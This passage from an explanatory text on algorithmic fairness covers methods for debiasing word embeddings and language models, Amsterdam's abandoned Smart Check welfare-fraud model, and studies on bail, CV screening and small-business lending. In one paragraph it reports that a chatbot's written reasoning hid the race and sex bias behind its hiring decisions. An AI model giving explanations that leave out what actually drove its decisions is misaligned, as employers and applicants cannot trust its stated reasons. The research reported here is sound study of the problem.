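Debiasing a language model is harder because there may be no single decision to adjust. An early approach changed the word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way of removing gender from them in *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?* They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction, g, and scaled it to length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they then subtracted the part of its embedding, w, that lay along this direction:

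w′ = w − (w·g)g

The product w·g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and g were (1, 0). If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), then w·g is 0.6 and the new embedding is (0, 0.8). If "engineer" is (−0.6, −0.8), its new embedding is (0, −0.8). Neither word now leans towards "she" or "he".

But the second number still separates the two words. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and many of them can carry traces of gender, because words that people associate with women also tend to appear near one another. In their 2019 paper *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg showed that the projection removed the bias its own measure detected but left much of the rest. After debiasing, words that had leaned female still clustered together, as did words that had leaned male, and a classifier could learn which way a word had originally leaned.

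*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes LEACE, one of the later methods that went further. LEACE makes the average representation of each group identical, so that no linear classifier, meaning one that adds up weighted numbers, can recover the group. But it needs examples with group labels, and it suits models that summarise a text in one list of numbers better than chatbots, which compute a new list for every word or part of a word.

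### Retraining chatbots

Developers can also balance a language model's training text with a form of counterfactual data augmentation, for example by adding a sentence about a female engineer for every sentence about a male one. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* shows that a simple version of the idea, applied to a model already in use, doesn't ensure fair treatment of each individual.

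Extra training can improve results on one test and worsen them on another. In *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 on examples from one stereotype benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, and tested it on another, StereoSet. They also did the reverse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Topic | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after |
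|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Race | 41% | 12% |
| CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Gender | 48% | 41% |
| StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Race | 36% | 36% |
| StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Gender | 21% | 43% |

The gains from training on CrowS-Pairs carried over to StereoSet well for race but only slightly for gender. Training on StereoSet did not help with race on CrowS-Pairs, and it doubled the share of stereotyped answers about gender. Replacing the training examples with paraphrases, which Kazi and colleagues hoped would help the model generalise, made GPT-3.5 give more stereotyped answers in all four StereoSet categories. They used only 8 or 20 training examples for each type of bias and the model is old, so the experiment is better evidence of the risk of trusting one benchmark than of what developers can now achieve.

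Chatbot developers do much more extensive post-training, in which a model learns partly from people's ratings of its answers. But the results on dialect and job applications suggest that post-training can leave in place a bias that raters don't notice, and that it may also overcorrect, making a model favor the group it would otherwise have disadvantaged.

### Instructions and reasoning

The easiest fix is to tell a chatbot not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In tests with paired applications and a simple prompt, the instructions reduced the gaps in interview rates to nearly zero.

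They worked much less well when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. Adding material from Meta's careers page took Mistral Small 24B from a gap of 2 percentage points to one of 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The researchers suspected that the page's language about diversity was the cause, but the gaps were similar after they deleted it.

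Making the commercial models reason before answering removed the gap on the Meta prompts. The gap returned when the researchers added that only the top 10 per cent of candidates should get an interview. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

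Apsel and Jones tested how reasoning affects scores on Bai and colleagues' word association task, in which 1 is the most stereotyped score and 0 is neutral. They ran the task 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
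| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they prompted it to think step by step.

A second experiment suggests why reasoning helped. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral words, but people mostly write about causing bad things and restoring good ones. The models associated words like "cause" with unpleasant terms and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones think it may instead bring in values that developers taught the models about race, gender and similar topics. This would also explain why the effect varies so much between companies,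 although they could not check this inside the commercial models.

A user can prompt something similar after the model has answered. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) had GPT-4o assign words to "Sara" or "John". It gave Sara the family words and John the career words. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills got similar results in more than ten repetitions. However, he did not measure whether the question led to fairer decisions. An employer with thousands of applications would also have to build the question into its process for it to have any effect.

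### Editing a model's activations

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, can differ between groups even when its answers don't. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined this in three small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They compared the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners. The average difference gave them an "expertise" direction, much like the gender direction in word embeddings. They then asked the models professional questions and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman".

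The expertise score rose when the user claimed a relevant profession, as it should. It also varied with users' race, gender and income, although not always in the stereotypical direction. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. The difficulty of the answers' language changed with income but little with race or gender. The paper's evidence on race and gender is mixed, because a figure caption reports no significant differences between those groups.

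Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the direction affected behaviour by shifting the activations along it while the models assessed 111 résumés. Pushing Llama-3-8B towards "novice" lowered its hiring rate from 95.3 to 41.2 per cent. Without such a push, none of the models hired demographic groups at significantly different rates. The study shows that equal hiring rates don't prove that a model represents people equally, and Fuentes and Mueller suggest that unusual prompts or further training could make the internal differences affect the models' behaviour. The study doesn't offer a fix or show that these differences harm anyone in normal use.

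Karvonen and Marks did develop a fix that works on activations. At each layer of a model, it has four steps.

1. Average the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as Black and White people.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjust it for how much each number normally varies, and scale it to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along that direction, b.
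4. Whenever the model processes a text, move its activations, v, to that point.

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, then b is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, and their values in other directions stay the same. The researchers first tried setting b to zero, which gives the formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to words, but this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

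The midpoint version reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. Overall interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The method could well leave traces of race and gender in the activations, as projection did in embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether a classifier could still recover gender, while Karvonen and Marks tested whether race or sex still changed the decision. An employer cares mainly about the decision, but a fix that passes only the second test may fail when the model is used for a different task.

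So far, the edit has carried over to new situations better than instructions have. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short, artificial scenarios in which names and similar details indicated race and sex, then applied them to real résumés. They also tested résumés without names that instead listed membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this gap too. This is encouraging for cases like the women's college in Frank's files, where deleting names and sex would not be enough.

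These tests all involved choosing whom to interview and covered only two racial groups and two sexes. The prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Karvonen and Marks also cite a study by Nguyen and Tan in which a related edit roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a LessWrong forum post, cautions that simple datasets are a poor test of such methods and that even the newer, more complex studies use fairly artificial settings.

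Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals. An employer has this access if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but not if it uses a commercial chatbot. With a chatbot, it has to rely on the developer's post-training, its own instructions and any reasoning the model offers, and retest the combination whenever the prompt or the model changes.

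## Why did Amsterdam abandon its attempt at a fair welfare algorithm?

Most debiasing experiments use old records, where a wrong prediction harms nobody. Amsterdam tried reweighing on people applying for welfare. Its model, Smart Check, selected applications for investigation, and the first version wrongly flagged foreign citizens more often than Dutch ones. The city reweighed the training data until most of that gap disappeared, then ran the model on live applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreign ones. The number of investigations also rose, although the city had built the model to reduce it.

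The details are public because the city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents in response to a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists sent the city tests to run and received only totals. They reported their findings with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

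### Earlier Dutch scandals

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over this in 2021. The profiling used parents' nationality, including dual nationality, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026) by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a national advisory commission on discrimination. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) concerns another national system, SyRI, which a Dutch court found in 2020 to violate human rights.

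Local governments had problems with fraud scoring too. For two decades, more than a hundred municipalities scored benefit recipients with a "fraud scorecard", which Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes as a spreadsheet and a script. Amsterdam used the scorecard, whose risk factors included neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Rotterdam suspended a different model, which Lighthouse found was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

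Concern about bias in Amsterdam extended beyond software. In a letter to the city council, officials listed the questions they had to answer about the welfare department, including how it prevented bias when handling applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020).

### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. Until 2007, it visited every applicant at home.

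The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

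The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns how much each feature contributes and adds the contributions into a risk score. Staff could therefore see how much someone's assets, for example, had raised their score, but not whether a feature was acting as a proxy for migration background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation.

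The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Each case was labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that this left room for subjective judgement. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam and one of the outside experts the city consulted, warned that the model could pick up biases from these investigations.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and in response to its comments they cut the number of features and dropped age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening everyone with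 an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway, and its research site, Open Research Amsterdam, lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation to which the council gave "valuable input".

### The first model's errors

In May 2022, city analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse published these figures for the first model:

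| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those with nothing to investigate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate had a 44 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. By that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so someone who cared only about the reliability of flags could conclude that the model was too hard on the Dutch.

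The measures disagree because the groups' base rates differ. Dividing the share of the whole group wrongly flagged by the false positive rate gives the share with nothing to investigate:

- Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53 per cent, so the base rate is about 47 per cent.
- Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40 per cent, so the base rate is about 60 per cent.

This difference is enough to produce the gap in false positive rates. For Dutch applicants, the model found 44 per cent of the cases that deserved investigation, and 60 per cent of its flags were correct. If both figures had been the same for non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would still have been about 43 per cent.

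Much therefore depends on whether the base rates are accurate for applicants in general. They are too high to describe ordinary applicants, since caseworkers used to flag only about 7 per cent of people. They look more like rates from the training data, where officials had labelled over half the cases "investigation-worthy". Officials had also chosen whom to investigate in the first place, so the figures cannot show that foreign applicants in general made more mistakes than Dutch ones.

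The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all people in each group. An investigation without cause can be distressing, and officials wanted the groups to share that burden equally. They thought the share of flags that were wrong reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

This choice is defensible, but it protects innocent people less equally than it seems to. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70 per cent of each group, the false positive rate would have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, well above the 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. A group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer innocent members, so wrongly flagging the same share of the whole group means flagging a larger share of its innocent members.

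By the city's measure, the first model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, however, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

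### What reweighing changed

The city reweighted its training data according to whether people had a Western or non-Western nationality. It gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less among past cases that deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that did not. The 15 features stayed the same, but the new weights weakened the link in the data between features common among non-Western applicants and cases that deserved investigation.

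This worked on the city's chosen measure, as the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw the results as a reason to continue.

Flags against Dutch applicants were already wrong more often than flags against non-Dutch applicants, and the reweighing that produced this improvement widened that gap substantially. Lighthouse calls the trade-off mathematically guaranteed. That is a little too strong, because a change can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. For example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in both selection rates and false positive rates.

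The first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighing widened the difference. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The city also did not try to correct the bias against men.

### The pilot

In the pilot, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to have a real problem than those flagged by caseworkers. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones.

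Sources disagree about when the pilot ran and when the city shelved the project. Lighthouse's methodology says the pilot ran from June to August 2023. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says April to July, while the Pulitzer Center's account says officials had set March as the starting date. The register entry describes the pilot as still under way, so its dates may have been a plan. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but the other two Lighthouse accounts say the city announced the decision in late November 2023.

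A more important disagreement is whether the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. The methodology says it fully did, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center's account says that a human reviewed the same applications at the same time. The register may explain the discrepancy. It describes an enforcement employee checking each flagged application before a full investigation, and a different employee making the final decision on benefits. These checks are human review, but they would not show whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

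### Why the results changed

The pilot's results are fairly well documented, but there is less evidence about what caused them. Of Lighthouse's explanations, the best supported is that the threshold for flagging was too low. Wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, as happens when a threshold is low.

The training data could explain why. If half the training cases deserved investigation, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27 to 1. Suppose that only 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and that nothing else differs. The overall odds are then 7 to 93 instead of even, so the odds at the 0.56 threshold fall to 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096 to 1. An application with that score would have only a 9 per cent chance of deserving investigation. The 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not a known rate of real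 problems, but the calculation shows how badly a threshold chosen on the training data can fit ordinary applications.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the new bias against women and Dutch nationals. There is little evidence to show what caused that bias. The mismatch with the training data cannot fully explain it, because the same mismatch existed in the earlier test on real applications. The applicants may have changed, since the earlier applications dated from the Covid-19 pandemic, or the reweighing may have been too strong a correction for the 2023 applicants.

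Inconsistent labels are another possible explanation. Whether a flag counted as wrong depended on an employee's judgement, and the pilot's wrong flags fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' own. This is conjecture, but if staff cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily after looking at their files, flags against them would more often count as mistakes, whether a caseworker or the model had raised them.

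Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a relative difference of 22 per cent. A model with no sex bias would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in six. With shares of 20 and 24.4 per cent, the figure would be about one in thirty. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because Lighthouse found that the bias had reversed for most of the groups it examined, although those groups overlap.

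The audit had weaknesses. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighed model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were the same, and Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### Whether to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

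Some critics saw the pilot as confirmation that the idea had been wrong from the start. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, had warned that reweighing by nationality could leave a bias against groups such as migrant women. He also objected to judging people by data about their past behaviour, an objection that more testing could not resolve. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had distrusted the project from the beginning.

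Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard, given that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so.

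Berkers is right that stopping was not a neutral choice, but the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model. The model led the city to investigate more people, found problems at about the same rate and wrongly flagged the same groups. Returning to caseworkers was reasonable on that evidence, though leaving their bias uncorrected is harder to defend. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025 and does not appear to have published it since.

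Amsterdam also had options besides a model or a caseworker. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme recommends that Dutch authorities stop data-driven profiling and check either everyone or a random sample. Random checks would give every applicant the same chance of being investigated, but they would be wasteful if the Participation Council's figure is right, because about 97 of every 100 people checked would have committed no fraud. Checking everyone avoids unequal selection but can be intrusive, as Amsterdam's old policy of visiting every home shows. A light check of everyone's paperwork would be easier to justify than visiting every home.

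### After Smart Check

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applications. The city's register now lists Smart Check as out of use. But after its last update, in September 2025, the entry still included the pre-pilot claims that the model selected cases better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

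The debate over profiling continues nationally. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that Amnesty wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and an end to agencies' use of it in the meantime. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, presents a new national guideline to help public bodies judge whether their profiling algorithms are fair. Unequal treatment in benefits enforcement also persists. In October 2026, Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reported that an internal analysis by the benefits agency UWV found its fraud unit had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

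De Zwart had suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Since 2022, the national benefits service has used a model with a similar aim, which finds parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit so that the service can offer them personal help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch Court of Audit found serious flaws in the algorithm and worried that the service could use what parents told their helpers to investigate them for fraud. Staff who look for benefit abuse could also read the helpers' notes.

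## When has machine learning reduced discrimination?

Amsterdam's model was no fairer than the caseworkers. In several other cases, a disadvantaged group fared better under a model than under human decision-makers, or would have if the model had been used. The most detailed evidence, on bail and CV screening, comes from simulations with old records. Large field studies have also covered lending and job interviews, but the software in them either did not predict anyone's behaviour or left the hiring decision to people.

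### Knee pain

Radiologists use a scale from the 1950s to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on X-rays. Black patients in the United States report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade misses.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. Among patients outside the training data, the grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. So if Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points between patients with the same grade and 5.7 points between patients with the same prediction.

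Patients' own reports of pain are more subjective than an expert's grade, but the network receives only the X-ray, so it can learn only about pain that has some visible correlate there. Networks trained on less racially and economically diverse groups of patients explained less of the gap.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* points out that the researchers built this model to remedy a disparity, whereas other studies had used machine learning to detect one. The remedy would be better access to treatment, since doctors consider the grade when deciding who should have a knee replacement. Using the network's score instead would have roughly doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified.

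The main doubt is that the network may have detected patients' race. Image models can often identify race from an X-ray, and a network that did so could narrow the gap just by predicting more pain for every Black patient. A hospital should therefore check that the predictions also distinguish Black patients with more pain from those with less. The study did not test whether operating on the additional patients would relieve their pain.

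### Bail

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict who would miss a court date if released. State law required judges to consider only this risk. The model used the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race or sex.

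The researchers then simulated a rule that detained the people with the highest predicted risk. If the rule detained as many people as the judges had, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 per cent. If it instead allowed as many missed court dates as before, detentions would fall by 41.9 per cent, from about 26 of every 100 defendants to about 15.

The table shows the racial composition of the people detained when the total number detained stays the same. About 82 per cent of all defendants were Black or Hispanic.

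| Who decides | Black or Hispanic share of people detained | Change in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 89% | – |
| Model | 90% | −24.7% |
| Model, with each group's share of detentions capped at its share of defendants | 82% | about −23% |

Without the cap that the researchers imposed, the model would have left the racial composition of the jail almost unchanged. With the cap, the reduction in missed court dates was smaller by less than 2 percentage points. Detaining fewer people would help Black and Hispanic defendants even without a cap, because they made up about nine-tenths of the people in jail.

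Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have come to court, so the simulation behind these figures assumes that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This is too optimistic if judges noticed warning signs in court that the records leave out. The researchers therefore ran a second test that uses only known outcomes. It works because cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

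1. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80.
2. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The court knows which of them came back.
3. Use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 and count them as detained.
4. Compare the missed court dates of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 people whom the strict judge released.

In the New York data, the model could match the strict judges' results while detaining about 48 per cent as many extra people. This is good evidence that the judges were misjudging risk and that the model's advantage doesn't come only from the guess about jailed defendants.

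The outcome, a missed court date, is also less vulnerable to uneven policing than the arrests in the COMPAS data, because courts record missed dates regardless of who the defendant is. But the defendants' criminal records still depend on policing. In a real court, the model would probably advise judges, who could ignore its advice.

### CV screening

Hiring has the same problem of missing outcomes, and an ordinary model can make it worse. If a firm has interviewed few people from some group, the model has little data on that group. If the model then gives members of that group low scores, the firm interviews even fewer of them and never finds out whether the scores were wrong.

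In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) treat hiring as a bandit problem, in which a gambler can learn which slot machine pays best only by trying several. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters there rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their CVs alone, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

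The researchers built two models from the interviews held in 2016 and 2017. An ordinary model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. A second model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × bonus

bonus = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average list, and V records how much the features vary and occur together in the training data. The bonus is large for someone whose features are rare among past interviewees. With a single yes-or-no feature and n past interviewees, it simplifies to

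bonus = |x − x̄| ÷ √(n × x̄ × (1 − x̄))

Suppose Frank's firm has interviewed 1,000 people, 100 of whom attended a women's college. Then x̄ is 0.1 and the square root is about 9.5. The bonus is 0.9 ÷ 9.5 for applicants from the women's college and 0.1 ÷ 9.5 for everyone else.

| | Women's college | Other colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of being hired | 10% | 20% |
| 1.96 × bonus | 18.6 points | 2.1 points |
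| Score | 28.6 | 22.1 |

The ordinary model would rank applicants from other colleges higher, while the model with the bonus would rank those from the women's college higher. After 400 more interviews with applicants from the women's college, the bonus shrinks to 7.0 points for them and 3.9 for the others. If those interviews raise the college's predicted chance to 25 per cent, its applicants score 32.0 against 23.9 for the others, and the firm keeps interviewing them. If the prediction stays at 10 per cent, they score 17.0 and the model again ranks the other colleges higher. The bonus therefore gives applicants from a rarely interviewed group an initial advantage, which lasts only if the interviews go well.

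Li and colleagues had both models choose from the people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, selecting as many for interview as the recruiters had.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Ordinary model | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
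| Hired, of those interviewed | – | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models found people the company was much more likely to hire, but the ordinary one cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while the other more than doubled it without a diversity target. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them in the data and partly because they more often had other unusual features.

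The estimated hire rates are uncertain because many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed. The researchers estimated the rates by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the models' choices. This method would overstate the models' hire rates if recruiters had been rejecting weak candidates for reasons missing from the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and people chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than people chosen by lenient ones. The recruiters also never met the applicants at this stage, so they had little information beyond what was in the data.

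In a simpler check, the researchers took only the people who had been interviewed and ranked them with the bonus model and with another model that imitated the recruiters. Among those whom only one model ranked in the top half, the company had hired 16.6 per cent of the bonus model's picks and 6.3 per cent of the other model's.

A more serious weakness is that the study defines "quality" as receiving and accepting a job offer. If the final interviewers turn down good women, the extra interviews will teach the model that women are poor prospects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases may affect their measure. For a small number of employees, job ratings and promotions matched the models' scores better than they matched the recruiters' preferences, but the researchers call this evidence noisy.

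The gains for Black and Hispanic applicants also came largely out of the share of interviews going to Asian applicants, which fell by 14 percentage points. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, the model with the bonus still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. It also chose more Asian and fewer White applicants than the version that used those features. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using this kind of model.

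### Small business loans

The best evidence from lending is more about automation in general than machine learning. In 2020 the American government created the Paycheck Protection Program to help small firms through the Covid-19 pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans and the government guaranteed them in full, so lenders had no financial reason to worry about repayment. The size of a loan depended only on the firm's payroll. But banks received far more applications than they could process and had to decide whom to serve first.

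Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated owners' race from their names and locations. Black-owned firms received 26.5 per cent of the loans from financial technology companies, which had automated the whole process, but only 3.3 per cent of those from small banks. The two kinds of lender attract different customers, which could explain some of the gap, so the researchers also followed smaller banks that switched to automated processing during the programme. Before the switch, 4.4 per cent of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised the share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not switch.

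Some of that increase has little to do with prejudice. Lenders earned a 5 per cent fee on loans of up to $350,000, so a $15,000 loan brought in only $750, and processing it by hand might not be worthwhile. Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans and were more often in places with few bank branches. After the researchers accounted for loan size, firm location and similar factors, automation still raised the share by 4.3 percentage points.

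Another comparison comes closer to isolating how lenders treated applicants, because an online marketplace sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders nearly at random and applicants had no say in where theirs went. Technology companies were equally likely to lend to Black-owned firms and others, while conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms than to others. Being sent to a conventional lender also made a Black-owned firm 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from any lender.

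The benefit of automation was larger in places with more hostility towards Black people, which Howell and colleagues measured using several indicators, including racist Google searches, residential segregation and tests of implicit and explicit bias. This fits the "bias of crowds" view that average implicit bias scores reflect something about a place. The researchers conclude that automation reduced discrimination by leaving less for loan officers to decide. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which analyses documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, although the main results use public loan records.

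The study is strong evidence about real loans, but it can't show that a model that predicts default would be equally fair. The software mostly checked payrolls and other paperwork, and the guarantee meant that lenders didn't need to predict default. An ordinary lender would have to use repayment records, which can have the same gaps and biases as Frank's files.

### AI interviewers

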